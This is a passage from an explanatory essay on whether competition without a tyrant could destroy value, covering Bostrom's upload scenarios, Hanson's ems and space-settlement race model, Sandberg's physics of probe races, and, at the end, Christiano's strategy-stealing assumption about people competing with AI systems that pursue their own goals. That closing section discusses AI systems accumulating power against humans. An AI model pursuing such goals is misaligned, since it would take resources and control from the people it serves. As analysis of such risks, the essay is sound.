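El and Zou come closest to studying selection, because their training keeps the messages that win and discards the rest. But they set the rules, and the models could not change them. Real competitors often can, and American pork producers are trying to in Congress. Experiments with fixed rules can't show how often the winners of one contest use their gains to change the rules of the next.

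The evidence so far only weakly supports the idea that competing makes people behave worse. Critics of the sufficiency claim don't need that idea, and their argument would be stronger if it relied on selection, where a small but lasting advantage can matter more than a large change in anyone's behaviour.

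## Minds shaped by competition: outsourcing, drudgery and subsistence wages

For most of history the competitors have been people, who need sleep, enjoy company and take many years to raise. Competition could deprive them of leisure or make them dishonest, but it could not remove their capacity for enjoyment. In *The Future of Human Evolution*, Bostrom considers what might happen once minds can copy and redesign themselves. He thinks a civilisation with advanced technology and no tyrant could end up containing nobody whose welfare matters. He argues against the Panglossian view that evolution's past success gives us good reason to expect more success.

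### What past success can tell us

Bostrom objects that Earth's success may be luck, since only planets where life succeeded have anyone to look back on it. He calls this an observation selection effect. Some philosophers reject this reasoning because they think our existence is evidence that observers are common. On their view, our existence favours the hypothesis that life develops intelligence on 90 per cent of the planets where it begins over the hypothesis that it does so on only 0.1 per cent, by 900 to 1.

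Even then, life's long record of success would give us no more evidence than the fact that we exist. Bostrom grants that a much closer study of evolutionary history might overcome this problem.

He spends most of his paper on his other objection, that the trend may not last. Consciousness, play and friendship presumably lasted because they helped our ancestors survive and have children, or came with something that did. If they stop helping, their long history gives us little reason to expect them to continue.

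### Two futures without a tyrant

Both of Bostrom's scenarios involve mind uploading, which nobody can yet do for a human brain. Technicians would freeze a brain, slice it thinly and scan the slices, and software would use the scans to map the neurons and the strength of their connections. A computer running a model based on that map would think as the original person did.

In the outsourcing scenario, uploads learn to separate the parts of a mind and trade them. An upload who seldom does her accounts stops maintaining her own arithmetic module and rents one when she needs it. Later she rents a language module to express her thoughts, and then an executive module that scans her goals and makes her personal decisions. Modules built to a common standard work together more easily, so they displace unusual ones. Some uploads keep all their abilities, as some people today grow their own vegetables,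 but they are less efficient and lose ground. Eventually there may be no one left for the modules to serve.

Bostrom worries about a civilisation that could be very rich but have nobody in it to enjoy the wealth. Everything in it would be like a multinational company, which is more complex than any of its employees but which most people assume feels nothing. They would close the company without regret if it did no one any good. Bostrom does not object to machines replacing biological people, because he thinks a conscious mind on silicon matters just as much.

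Outsourcing might stop well before that point. A language module may work properly only with the arithmetic module it developed alongside, and both may need an executive module adapted to them. Companies keep some work in-house for a similar reason, because finding and supervising outside suppliers is costly. The most efficient bundle of abilities might therefore be about the size of a human mind. Bostrom accepts this possibility but sees no strong reason to count on it. Human minds evolved in brains that couldn't copy their parts or exchange large amounts of data with other brains, and uploads would not have those limits.

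In his drudgery scenario, the workers remain conscious but do only intense, repetitive work "aimed at improving the eighth decimal of some economic output measure". Those who stop to joke or play earn less and can afford fewer copies of themselves, so the next round of copying produces fewer minds like theirs.

### Why people today are unusual

Bostrom argues that the future could differ so much from the present because humans are in an evolutionary disequilibrium. Our inclinations developed under older conditions and don't maximise the number of our descendants under modern ones. A man who wanted as many children as possible would donate to sperm banks at every opportunity. Hardly any men do, because evolution gave us a desire for sex and a fondness for children, which were enough to make people reproduce before contraception let them have sex without having children.

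If technology and society stayed as they are, selection would gradually favour people whose genes or culture made them want large families. Bostrom (2009) gives the example of the Hutterites, a religious community that opposes birth control and whose women averaged nine children. Suppose a group with that birth rate starts as one person in a million and keeps all its children, while everyone else just replaces themselves. The group would grow 4.5-fold each generation and make up half of humanity after a little over nine generations. In reality, many Hutterites left, and those who stayed now have much smaller families. The argument requires only that some group eventually keeps both its members and its birth rate.

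In *This is the Dream Time*, Robin Hanson calls our era a "dreamtime" in which people are rich enough to act on false beliefs and on values that don't help them compete. *Humanity becomes more untilitarian with time* reproduces a passage predicting that fast-growing groups will push incomes down to near subsistence "unless strong central controls prevent it". Bostrom and Hanson largely agree about where unrestrained reproduction leads but disagree about how bad it would be.

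### Copying against growth

Average income rises only while the economy grows faster than the population. That has been possible for two centuries partly because people choose small families and children take years to grow up. A copy of an upload could start work immediately with all the original's skills, and Bostrom thinks the number of uploads might double in days or less.

Suppose the number of copies doubles every day and the economy doubles every 30 days, far faster than any economy has ever grown. The table shows each quantity as a multiple of its starting value.

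| Day | Size of the economy | Number of minds | Income per head |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1.26 | 1,024 | 1/813 |
| 20 | 1.59 | about 1 million | about 1/661,000 |
| 30 | 2 | about 1.07 billion | about 1/537 million |

If copying continued unchecked, income per head would fall more than 500-million-fold in a month. But every copy needs a computer and electricity, so copying has to slow down once income reaches subsistence. A population that started with 1,000 times the subsistence income would get there in about ten days, and one that started with a million times would take about 21 days, so initial wealth delays this very little. Economic growth makes even less difference, since without any growth the fall by day 30 would be only twice as large.

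A welfare state that promised a minimum income to every new copy of a person would quickly go bankrupt. A commenter on *Superintelligence 18*, a reading-group post about Bostrom's later book *Superintelligence*, suggests treating all the copies of one person as a single household with one vote and one basic income. A household that copied itself freely would impoverish only itself. This would protect careful households, much as the voting rules that Goldstein and Salib list would protect elections. But another commenter replies that most minds would probably belong to the households with many copies, and that careful households would still have to defend their property against rivals who spent everything on competing.

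Settling space would only postpone the problem. If a civilisation expanded in every direction at the speed of light, the volume it controlled would grow with the cube of time. Between year 1,000 and year 10,000, that volume would increase 1,000-fold, while a population that doubled only once a century would increase about a billion billion billion-fold. So the argument doesn't depend on copying being fast, because any steady percentage growth in population eventually outpaces the growth in available space.

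### Hanson's age of em

In *The Age of Em* (2016), Hanson uses standard economics and other sciences to work out what a society of uploaded minds, which he calls ems (short for brain emulations), would be like. Most ems would think much faster than humans, live in a few dense, hot cities, and spend most of their time working in virtual reality. Humans would live on the margins, mostly in comfortable retirement on investment income. In *When Simulations Replace Reality*, Horgan's interview with him for Scientific American, Hanson says that most ems would be copies of the few hundred humans who turned out to be most productive.

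Wages fall because ems are cheap to make. If a job pays more than it costs to run an em, someone can profit by making another copy to do it, and copying continues until wages are barely above that cost. On The Jim Rutt Show, a podcast, Hanson says that factories could turn out ems as fast as anyone wanted. Talent would not protect an em's wages, because a brilliant lawyer would be as easy to copy as a mediocre one.

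The gap between wages and subsistence matters because it determines how long an em could live on her savings. In his review *The Age of Em* (2016), Peter McCluskey asks whether wages would be 50 per cent or 1 per cent above subsistence, and reads Hanson as hinting at the higher figure. At 50 per cent, an em who spent only what she needed to subsist could save enough in a year to live for six months without work, compared with less than four days at 1 per cent.

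Hanson thinks these lives would be well worth living. In a blog post, *Lift Up Your Eyes*, he argues that most people in poor societies have plenty of joy and satisfaction, citing a survey in which the happiest countries included Nigeria, Mexico and El Salvador. Em poverty would also lack most of what makes human poverty miserable, since ems need not suffer hunger, illness, dirt or exhaustion, and virtual luxury costs almost nothing. Most of their jobs would be fairly interesting because machines would do the dull work, and poverty would carry little shame because nearly everyone would be poor.

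He also asks readers to judge the em world from its residents' point of view. Foragers often despised the way farmers lived, and farmers have often despised industrial life. *Superintelligence 18* quotes his comparison with parents tempted to disown a child, who ought to study the child's life carefully first. He accepts that someone who has studied the em world carefully might still reject it. Someone who wants to maximise total welfare might welcome it, as they might welcome farming, because it would contain so many more lives.

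The economist Bryan Caplan, writing for Econlib (2016), thinks Hanson greatly overstates how pleasant the ems' world would be, since employers could threaten ems with pain or sudden deletion. Hanson argues in the book that employers in advanced industries rarely use pain today, which suggests that it doesn't work well. Caplan answers that they avoid it because free workers would quit, and that Stalin's nuclear scientists worked hard partly because they feared execution. Much therefore depends on whether ems can quit. In comments on *Superintelligence 18*, Hanson insists that a low wage is not slavery. That is true legally, but an em with four days' savings could not easily quit.

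Asking ems whether they are content would not settle the question, because selection would favour those who don't complain. Caplan expects employers to copy humble workaholics with little personal life. *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* finds a very large economic advantage in emulations willing to die for the group. An employer could save a worker's state at its most productive moment, run copies from that state, and delete them when they tired. Workers who objected to deletion would cost more to employ, so those who remained might sincerely approve of a system that most people alive today would find horrifying.

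Still, Hanson's ems are recognisably human. He tells Horgan that they inherit roughly our range of desires, even those that no longer serve a purpose. He also limits his forecast to the period before the economy changes again into something he can't foresee. Bostrom worries about a later period, when competitors can edit minds as well as copy them.

### Would the most efficient workers be happy?

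Bostrom (2014), in *Would Maximally Efficient Work Be Fun?*, an excerpt from *Superintelligence*, warns against judging ems' happiness by imagining how we would feel in their place. Human workers provide only slightly better evidence. In worldwide surveys, people rate their happiness at an average of 3.1 on a scale from 1 to 4, and richer countries score only modestly higher. But nobody had edited the minds of the people surveyed. An employer could adjust an em's mood with the digital equivalent of a drug, so ems would feel whatever made them most productive.

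Nobody knows which state of mind would make workers most productive. Joyful eagerness might be best for most jobs, in which case an economy of brain emulations could be close to paradise. Or cheerful workers might waste time daydreaming, while anxious ones concentrated on avoiding mistakes. Humans may be cheerful partly because looking healthy and confident made our ancestors popular, but an employer who could inspect a worker's mind directly would have little use for such signals. Bostrom compares the worst case to running uphill on a treadmill for 49 years, with no break until death. He adds that even constant pleasure might not make the outcome good, since other things may matter too.

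In *Superintelligence*, the owners of capital choose the workers' moods. A defender of the sufficiency claim could fairly object that such owners would rule their workers as completely as any totalitarian state rules its subjects, so this future would not avoid totalitarianism. The objection doesn't apply to the uploads in the outsourcing scenario, who choose to give up their own abilities, or to self-employed workers who give up leisure to keep pace with their rivals. These cases therefore test the claim better, even if slavery would be the more obvious evil.

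McCluskey's *Ems Evolve* (2017) replies directly to Bostrom. McCluskey doubts that drudgery would be so bad, because people could redesign themselves to enjoy work without losing much of what he values. He also expects that a civilisation will have no reason to keep working once it has turned all nearby matter into the best possible computers and sent probes to settle everywhere else. It can then spend its resources on fun. It might still need to guard against hostile neighbours, though he guesses this would be necessary at only a few borders.

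He sees a more serious problem in small disadvantages that compound. Storing the capacity for fun should take only a tiny fraction of the resources that a mind needs. But if playful minds left 0.01 per cent fewer copies in each round of copying, their numbers would halve relative to the others after about 6,900 rounds, or 19 years if the rounds were daily. McCluskey is fairly optimistic that everyone could agree to accept such a small disadvantage, and for edited copies of existing ems he thinks there would be time to act after violators had become noticeable. But he also says that an authority would have to be able to inspect and understand almost any software.

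Bostrom doubts that people who value joy would pay enough to preserve it. Each would prefer that the others pay, like the million neighbours of a smoky factory, and all of them could end up with a future they dislike.

### Would selection remove consciousness?

Kaj Sotala's *Technology will destroy human nature* compares Bostrom's scenarios with a 1967 experiment by the biologist Sol Spiegelman. He put viral RNA in a dish with everything it needed to copy itself, then repeatedly moved some of the copies to fresh dishes. Strands that copied themselves faster took over. After 74 generations, the RNA had shrunk from 4,500 units to 220, because it no longer had to infect anything or build a protein coat.

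Spiegelman's experiment shows how quickly selection can remove what an environment doesn't require. But his dish required almost nothing, whereas an economy of uploads would still require planning, invention and negotiation. Selection would remove consciousness only if something else could do those jobs more cheaply.

Carlsmith suggests that competition might be unable to eliminate consciousness, because any intelligent agent that can reflect on itself and model both itself and the world might be conscious. In that case, even a ruthlessly competitive future would contain a great deal of consciousness. He treats this as an open question and is less hopeful about pleasure. Hanson, replying to a comment by Tom West on Caplan's article, says that nobody knows of a part of the brain for self-awareness that could be cut out while leaving the rest working. West answered that people who could emulate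 a whole brain would surely understand its components well enough to manipulate them.

Even if Carlsmith is right, outsourcing could still eliminate consciousness, because his suggestion concerns whole agents that reflect on themselves, and a rented arithmetic module doesn't have to be one. Consciousness would be safe only if self-reflective minds were also the most efficient way to organise the work, or if networks of modules were themselves conscious, and nobody knows whether either is true.

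McCluskey argues that it matters how the loss would happen. If a single identifiable change removed consciousness, people who cared about it could refuse. He thinks that people who lost interest as soon as it became inconvenient had never cared much, like those who feared that cameras would steal their souls until cameras became useful. But if we could double what remained by giving up a millionth of what we value, we might accept that trade again and again, and McCluskey finds this harder to answer. He also accepts that farming may have caused a lasting reduction in happiness. Early farmers wanted to be happy, so losing something isn't good evidence that people never valued it.

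### Play as a signal

People also dance, joke and write poetry, and our ancestors did so long before modern wealth, so the current disequilibrium can't explain these habits. Many biologists think that apparently wasteful displays are hard-to-fake signals. A peacock with a huge tail must be strong, because a weak one could not grow the tail and survive. Perhaps future minds will keep music and humour to show off their abilities.

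Bostrom has several doubts about this. Many natural displays exist to attract mates, which uploads would not need because they would reproduce by copying. Minds could also prove their qualities with fewer resources, for example by letting an auditor inspect them, just as a bank checks a borrower's accounts rather than his watch. Future signals might be as beautiful as a nightingale's song, but not every display is worth having. Kwakiutl chiefs in the American Northwest competed by publicly destroying their own wealth, and young men sometimes show their courage through gang violence.

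Auditing works best for qualities that can be measured. A bank can check a balance, but an inspector may find it hard to tell from a mind's code whether it will have new ideas next year. Displays of wit could survive in jobs where originality matters and tests for it are poor. That gives some hope for a little playfulness, though probably only as much as is economically worthwhile.

### Would competition at least give life a purpose?

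Bostrom's later book *Deep Utopia* (2024) is about nearly the opposite problem. If technology could give everyone almost anything they wanted, there might be nothing difficult and important left to do, and people might lose their sense of purpose. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel replies in *Evolutionary Considerations Against a Plastic Utopia* (2025) that competition would prevent this. Even if our descendants used 99.99 per cent of the energy within reach and expanded at 99.99 per cent of the speed of light, their resources would be finite, and growing populations would soon make them scarce. For example, someone who wanted to turn a mountain into candy would have to compete with thousands of superintelligent rivals who wanted it for something else.

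He uses the same point against the philosopher Susan Schneider, who has suggested that a superintelligence might not be conscious because everything would come easily to it. In humans, conscious effort seems to go with new and difficult tasks, while routine ones become automatic. If rivals kept making life difficult, superintelligent minds might continue to need something like conscious effort. This reply is promising, but it assumes that difficult thinking must be conscious in any kind of mind, not just in ours.

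Schwitzgebel doesn't expect the competition to be purely hostile, because evolution often rewards cooperation and group selection might favour loyalty and companionship. He also suggests that sexual selection might favour artistic taste or benevolence, although this wouldn't apply to minds that reproduce by copying themselves.

His argument answers the fear of boredom better than the fear of drudgery. Bostrom's overworked uploads would have plenty of difficult tasks, and their survival would depend on doing them well. If purpose only requires striving hard for something that matters to you, they might have more of it than many people do today. But if the goal must also be worth achieving, the difficulty that competition creates is not enough, and a hard-won improvement in the eighth decimal place may not be worth much.

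## Hanson's model of an uncontrolled race to settle space

Schwitzgebel expects our descendants to keep competing for resources however far they spread. In *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, Robin Hanson (1998) asked what sort of settlers would win such a contest if nobody controlled it. He mainly wanted to explain why astronomers see no sign of aliens, but his model also describes a possible future for us. In it, many independent colonies compete with nobody in overall charge, and those at the frontier put almost everything they have into reaching the next star.

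### What the model assumes

The settlers in the model send out "seeds", automated craft that can build a colony from local materials. A seed lands at an "oasis", Hanson's term for a star or other rich source of matter and energy. The colony grows for a while and then launches its own seeds.

The argument rests on four assumptions. Settlers' preferences vary, or can change from one generation to the next. Each colony is independent enough to act on its own preferences. Nobody can enforce property rights in unclaimed star systems, so each one goes to whoever gets there first. The wave of settlement has spread long enough, without meeting a wave from elsewhere, for selection to have determined how settlers at the front behave.

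Hanson defends the assumption about property by pointing out that rules would be hard to enforce on anyone travelling at a large fraction of the speed of light. To simplify the model, he also assumes that technology has stopped improving, that all oases are alike (he relaxes this later), and that each seed flies past many oases before it lands.

Hanson doesn't assume that settlers are greedy. Suppose some colonies prefer to stay at a star for a million years before moving on, while others leave after a century. After enough time, only descendants of the hasty colonies will be near the front. If they have inherited their ancestors' preferences, they will be hasty too.

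### The growth factor

Hanson measures a colony's success by the number of seeds it can expect to deliver to the next place:

G = R / (C·A)

R is the colony's net resources, meaning what it has left for seeds after accounting for the launching equipment, and it grows the longer the colony stays. C is the amount of resources needed for one more seed, which is higher for faster or tougher seeds. A is the number of seeds that must set out for one to survive the trip on average, and it rises with distance. R divided by C is the number of seeds launched, and dividing that by A gives G, the number that survive. A colony with 1 million units of resources and seeds that take 100 units each can launch 10,000. If one in 2,500 survives, G is 4.

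A line of colonies advances more slowly than its seeds fly, because each colony needs time to grow. If each hop covers x light-years and T years pass between one landing and the next, the line's average speed is x/T. At the front, every oasis ahead is still free, so the only limit is that the line must not die out. The front therefore moves at the highest x/T for which G is at least 1.

The table illustrates this with invented numbers. Seeds fly at 80 per cent of the speed of light, and half of those still working fail every 5 light-years. Colonies grow quickly for the first century and more slowly after that.

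| Years at the oasis | Seeds launched | Longest hop with one expected survivor | Years per generation | Average speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 16 | 20 light-years | 75 | 0.27c |
| 100 | 1,024 | 50 light-years | 162.5 | 0.31c |
| 200 | 4,096 | 60 light-years | 275 | 0.22c |

Colonies do better to leave after 100 years than after 50 or 200. At 50 years they have too few seeds to go far, and they gain little from staying a second century. This fits Hanson's proof that, when seeds fail at a constant rate per light-year, colonies at the front don't launch until their growth has started to slow.

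Some of the colonies that leave after 100 years might choose a safer hop of 40 light-years. On average, one in 256 of their seeds would survive, so each colony could expect four successors instead of one. But their average speed would be only 0.27c, and neighbours who hop the full 50 light-years would pull ahead. Whenever more than one seed per colony survives, the colonists could have flown further or left sooner. Some will do so and take the lead, until at the front only one of each colony's seeds, on average, founds a new colony. If colonists go further still, fewer than one seed survives on average and their line dies out.

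In the best row of the table, that means 1,023 of every 1,024 seeds are lost. Only resources are lost if the seeds are unconscious machines, but if they carry conscious minds, expanding the frontier depends on enormous numbers of deaths, although copies of those minds might survive elsewhere.

### How small advantages decide the race

A line of settlers that averages 0.50c takes 2 million years to travel a million light-years, while one that averages 0.51c arrives about 39,000 years earlier. When the faster line arrives, its rival is still almost 20,000 light-years behind, about a fifth of the width of our galaxy, and the faster settlers have had first choice of every star in between. A line could therefore lose the frontier because of a habit that slows it by 2 per cent, such as spending a few extra years at each star on something enjoyable.

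There is also great pressure to build tougher seeds. Suppose that one seed in a trillion survives a certain trip. If seeds fail at a constant rate per light-year, one in a million survives half the trip, since a millionth of a millionth is a trillionth. A tougher seed that can go twice as far at the same risk therefore has a one-in-a-million chance of surviving the whole trip. Each doubling of range cuts the number of seeds needed to its square root, so a million of these tougher seeds do as well as a trillion plain ones, and so do a thousand seeds that can go twice as far again.

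Colonists at the front would therefore put up to a million times as many resources into each seed for the first doubling, and up to a thousand times as many again for the second. This might use up a great deal of easily available material, but it isn't obvious how much of a whole star system they would use, and the paper does not estimate it.

### What the settlers leave behind

Hanson predicts that uncontrolled settlers would leave large regions with vast unused resources behind the frontier. He compares the wave of settlement to a wildfire that turns easy kindling into ash while leaving "slow-burning trunks mostly untouched". People who know the paper mainly from its title tend to summarise it, wrongly, as showing that the settlers would burn everything.

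Many colonists fall behind because of bad luck, such as a slow flight or a poor oasis. If they keep their ancestors' preferences, they try to catch up. They send out more seeds and accept worse oases, but won't accept growth below a certain rate. Enclosing a star to collect its light, or extracting most of its mass, might take too long to be worthwhile. They would rather take whatever supports fast growth and leave.

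Hanson uses this model to reconcile the possibility of alien settlers with what astronomers observe. A survey of 230 nearby Sun-like stars found that surrounding matter intercepted less than 1 per cent of each star's light. Aliens might have come through long ago without using most of the starlight. But the observations are equally compatible with there never having been any aliens nearby, so they give little support to the model.

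The settlers might leave behind nearly all the resources they found. A colony that captured all the light of a star like the Sun for 1,000 years would use only about one ten-millionth of what the star emits over its roughly 10-billion-year life. Faster ways of turning matter into energy could raise that share enormously, but the model is compatible with a loss of less than a millionth of the resources.

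Even if no one destroyed anything, a galaxy of stars that nobody ever used would be a loss by Bostrom's stricter standard, because it would fall far short of what was possible. Unlike destroyed resources, though, untouched stars would remain available to later settlers. Hanson allows for slower waves of settlers who want different things from the first. A second wave that started from the same place at 79 per cent of the speed would cover about half the volume that the first had covered, because volume grows with the cube of distance. He considers the neglect of such waves perhaps the most serious gap in his analysis.

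The computer engineer Wei Dai raised a related objection on a mailing list in March 1998. He suggested that if rival regions compete mainly at their borders, their interiors might stay relatively untouched. In his reply, *Re: Burning the Cosmic Commons*, Hanson (1998) doubted that this would last very long, but thought someone would have to model it to know.

### A frontier that fills in behind itself

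Ten years later, in *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* (2008), Hanson described the regions behind the front differently. Racing colonies might leave a few people at each oasis, or at a few rare ones. This takes so few resources that selection works against it only weakly. Those who stay can develop their star and send seeds to empty ones nearby, so a region that would otherwise be dead becomes busy and full. Hanson assumes that invading even a moderately developed oasis takes more resources than the invader could gain, so established residents can repel newcomers.

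The people who fill the interior would descend from racers but would no longer be racing. Hanson thinks their way of life would be somewhat arbitrary, since it would depend on quirks that selection at the front had failed to remove. It could be wonderful or horrible. So even if all the settlers at the front were driven and joyless, we couldn't infer from this what most of settled space would be like.

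Life for colonists at the front would be about as hard as it is for wild animals and has been for most humans through history. Hanson says the colonists could still find "value, nobility, and happiness" in their lives, and he defends the ems on the same grounds. He neither praises nor condemns this future, because he thinks his attitude to it should depend on the realistic alternatives.

The frontier meets both conditions of the sufficiency claim in relations between colonies, since many colonies compete and none can dominate the rest. The model does not describe politics inside a colony, but it does not require tyranny there. Whether the race is negative-sum depends on which generation's preferences we use. The first settlers may want comfort, art and company, and would all prefer an agreement to go slower. Their distant descendants at the front may want only to stay ahead, and would then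 have no complaint by their own standards.

Hanson gives at least a 5 per cent chance that his assumptions will fit at least 5 per cent of our descendants a million years from now. That is high for such a detailed forecast about so remote a time, but he is not predicting that the whole future will fit his assumptions.

### When coordination becomes impossible

Settlers could avoid the race if they coordinated. Hanson describes an extreme version, in which a strong central government lasts a million years and makes sure all colonists have nearly the same personality. Each colonist works to prevent deviation in neighbours, descendants and even their own future selves. Settlement would be slow if they all wanted it to be. A government that controlled people's personalities so closely would come close to violating the sufficiency claim's second condition, that totalitarianism is avoided, though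 a narrower authority might regulate only launches.

The decisive period starts when competitive settlement of other stars first becomes possible. At first, anyone who leaves without permission takes a big risk, because the economy around Earth is still growing and innovating quickly and can later send richer, more advanced forces to overtake them. That threat weakens as growth and innovation slow. Eventually everyone has much the same technology, and nothing sent from Earth can travel faster than light, so those who stayed behind can no longer effectively punish or reward colonists who are moving away fast enough.

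Hanson thinks coordination on the frontier is no longer feasible once enough colonists with varied personalities have got away. An agreement made after that would come too late, even if nearly everyone near Earth supported it. This claim is stronger than the observation that treaties are hard to enforce, and it depends on the speed of light as much as on politics.

Some cooperation could survive, and selection might even favour it. Colonists with common ancestors could keep their seeds from aiming at the same star and could shut out predators. Hanson calls the volume such a group occupies a "thread", because it trails back from the front along the group's path. Better-run threads would slowly take over more of the front. But their cooperation would make them better at racing, so it wouldn't help anyone who wants to slow the race down.

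### Long flights and few generations

Selection takes many generations to have an effect, and settling space may not take that many. Armstrong and Sandberg, in *Eternity in six hours* (2013), argue that a civilisation spread across many stars could fairly easily launch a project to settle the entire reachable universe, using only modest amounts of energy and resources. In their plan, a small part of one solar system supplies replicating probes for every reachable galaxy, and each probe that arrives repeats the process for the stars around it.

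By comparison, crossing a galaxy 100,000 light-years wide would take 2,000 of the 50-light-year hops in the table. If one type of colonist leaves 0.1 per cent more successors in each generation, it will outnumber a rival that was equally common at the start by more than seven to one after 2,000 generations, but by only 0.2 per cent after two. With fewer generations, preferences also have less opportunity to change, so the values of whoever launches the first probes matter more than the values that a long race would favour.

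Hanson's model rules out flights of this kind by assuming that no seed can reliably travel a million light-years in one voyage, and that frequent stops are the fastest way to go very far. This disagreement is partly about engineering. In *Space races* (2018), Sandberg calculates that the number of probes needed for one to arrive rises exponentially with the length of the trip and the density of dangerous dust. A few large probes are therefore enough on a sufficiently safe route, but even a huge number may not be enough on a dangerous one. Long flights are plausible if large dust grains are as rare as most estimates suggest, but nobody has tested a probe at close to these speeds.

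A single round of launches can still be a race. The first launchers might be unusually hasty, for example, and others might never catch them. But if the objection is right, there would be no long process that turns varied settlers into single-minded ones.

### The energy cost of speed

Relativity limits how much racers can gain by putting more resources into speed. Accelerating a mass m to speed v takes (γ − 1)mc² of energy, where γ = 1/√(1 − v²/c²), and γ grows without limit as v approaches the speed of light, c. The table gives the energy needed per kilogram, assuming none is wasted.

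| Speed | Energy per kilogram | Mass converted to energy per kilogram of probe | Time to cross a million light-years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5c | 1.4 × 10¹⁶ joules | 0.15 kg | 2,000,000 years |
| 0.9c | 1.16 × 10¹⁷ joules | 1.29 kg | 1,111,000 years |
| 0.99c | 5.47 × 10¹⁷ joules | 6.09 kg | 1,010,000 years |
| 0.999c | 1.92 × 10¹⁸ joules | 21.4 kg | 1,001,000 years |

Traveling at 0.99c instead of 0.9c takes about 4.7 times as much energy and saves roughly 101,000 years. Increasing the speed to 0.999c multiplies the energy by another 3.5 and saves only about 9,000 more years.

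In Sandberg's simple model of the trade-off, a group turns a fraction f of its matter into probes and converts the rest into energy to launch them. The probes then travel at √(1 − f²) times the speed of light. The group can keep about 44 per cent of its matter as probes if they travel at 0.9c, but only 14 per cent if they travel at 0.99c, which leaves it with about a third as many probes of the same size.

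Probes also have to slow down when they arrive, which usually means carrying fuel. Even with a perfect rocket that turns mass entirely into light, a probe that brakes from 0.87c needs a starting mass 3.7 times its payload. Fast probes also hit dust and gas. At 0.94c, interstellar gas heats each square metre of a probe's front with about 150 kilowatts. Thick shields could handle this for a while, but Sandberg expects some practical speed limit, beyond which a racer gains nothing by using more energy.

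He concludes that racers would need to devote only a tiny share of the available resources to speed. One solar system's worth of matter would be enough to send more than 5 million kilograms of probes, at about 0.96c, to each of the roughly 10²² stars in the reachable universe. A civilisation that needed far more energy could first harvest a somewhat larger region, because the matter available grows with the cube of the region's radius.

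This also changes who wins. If two groups start from the same place and can see what the other is doing, the richer one can match every launch with a faster probe and take every target. That would end the competition, so such a race wouldn't test the sufficiency claim unless the winner's colonies later became rivals. To win, the poorer group needs surprise or a better plan. In one of Sandberg's examples, the richer group spends its resources on a direct flight to a destination 200 light-years away and arrives in 240 years. The poorer group would take 361 years by the same method, but only 214 if it first gathers material from nearby stars.

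Settlers can also gain by waiting. On a journey of a billion light-years at close to the speed of light, going faster by a billionth of that speed makes up for a year's delay. The pressure to rush comes almost entirely from rival settlers, because without them a delay loses very little. In *The Precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2020) estimates that the expansion of the universe shrinks what we could reach by about one part in five billion each year, so a delay of a million years would lose only about 0.02 per cent of it.

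### Could racers still waste most of it?

People who study the long-run future were still arguing online in 2026 about how much such a race would waste. Those who expect little waste think racers could send an enormous number of probes at nearly top speed using a very small fraction of their resources, and that burning more would hardly help. Their critics accept that speed has diminishing returns but reply that settlers can also compete in numbers. They could send more ships to each target, with armed escorts, and keep adding more as long as their rivals do.

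In a simple example, two groups each own half of one galaxy and compete for a second galaxy of the same size. The resources they spend are lost, and each group wins a share of the second galaxy equal to its share of the total spending. If both spend a quarter of a galaxy, each keeps a quarter and wins half, for a total of 0.75. If one group alone raised its spending to 0.3, it would end up with about 0.745, and if it cut its spending to 0.2, about 0.744, so neither has a reason to change. If they had agreed to split the second galaxy without competing, each would have had a whole galaxy's worth, so the contest destroys a quarter of the two galaxies' resources.

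Total spending rises with the number of rivals, and with ten equal groups instead of two it reaches 90 per cent of the prize. The race is negative-sum even if none of the groups is cruel or unusual.

The result depends heavily on how large the prize is compared with what the racers already own. If the two groups were competing for 100 more galaxies, each would burn its entire half of the first, so together they would lose one galaxy out of 101, or about 1 per cent. The waste becomes large again if settlers can't reach distant galaxies directly and have to use up each new galaxy to win the next. The number of stops therefore matters here too, because it determines how often racers stake what they have won.

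The contest model also assumes that spending twice as much as a rival wins twice as much territory. That may be roughly right if fleets fight over each new system. It's wrong if the first probe to land can hold the system with few resources, because a thousand more probes arriving later would win nothing. Sandberg assumes that settlers can hold what they claim, since they could destroy their resources before an invader captured them. But he accepts that groups at the speed limit might still launch extra probes in the hope that one arrives first.

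One participant in the 2026 debate once thought that uncontrolled settlers would probably squander most of the galaxy. After looking into the physics, he lowered his credence to about 30 per cent, though he still saw no strong arguments either way. That seems reasonable, because the case for great waste needs several doubtful assumptions at once: short hops, quick ways to use up a star, and contests that settlers can win by using more resources. But the physics doesn't rule out any of these assumptions.

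Sandberg also does not conclude that uncontrolled settlement would be safe, because settlers can waste resources by using them too early, even if they use almost nothing on the race itself. Computing takes less energy at lower temperatures, and the universe is cooling. He cites earlier work he co-authored, according to which settlers could get up to 10³⁰ times as much out of the same resources by waiting for the very distant future. This gain matters mainly if most of what is valuable will happen in minds that run on computers. Settlers could have good reason to use everything immediately if they feared that a neighbour might attack, or if they had not agreed on rules before losing contact with one another.

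## Good values against values that seek only growth

Racers who waste resources only because their rivals do would all gain from a treaty. But some rivals might value growth for its own sake and see nothing wrong with the waste. If their values helped them win, those with good values could lose most of the future, even in a world with many competitors and no tyrant. How likely this is depends on how much caring about anything besides growth handicaps a competitor.

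### Copying a rival's strategy

The AI researcher Paul Christiano gives the optimistic answer in *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019). He considers people competing with AI systems that have their own goals. He assumes that for every strategy those systems could use to shape the long-run future, a group of people of similar size could use an equivalent one. The group would gain about as much "flexible influence", meaning power and resources that it can later use for any purpose.

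The usual example is a utilitarian, who tries to maximize happiness, competing with a machine that tries to maximize paperclips. Both need energy, matter and security first, so the utilitarian can build the same factories, sign the same treaties and fight the same wars as the machine. They act differently only at the end, when the utilitarian turns its resources into happy minds and the machine turns its resources into paperclips.

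The term "strategy stealing" comes from mathematics. In noughts and crosses, an extra move never hurts, so the second player can't have a strategy that always wins. If she had one, the first player could make any opening move and then follow her strategy himself, and both would win, which is impossible. This proof works because both players can make the same moves and have the same goal, three in a row. Rivals for the future have different goals, so the proof doesn't apply to them and strategy stealing is only an analogy.

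Even if the assumption holds, good agents can only keep the share they start with. If they hold a tenth of the world's power when the contest begins, they can expect about a tenth of the future.

Christiano meant the assumption as a premise for other arguments, and he accepts that it can fail. For example, people who care about the present will save less for the distant future. Suppose people and AI systems start with equal resources, people spend half of theirs on present needs, and both sides invest what they have left at the same rate of return. People will hold a third of the total from then on. Christiano calls this a one-time advantage for the AI systems. Wei Dai replies in a comment on the post that even a one-time loss could make us lose much of the universe's potential value. A continuing loss would be worse. If people spent an extra 1 per cent of their wealth every year, their holdings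 would halve relative to the AI systems' about every 69 years.

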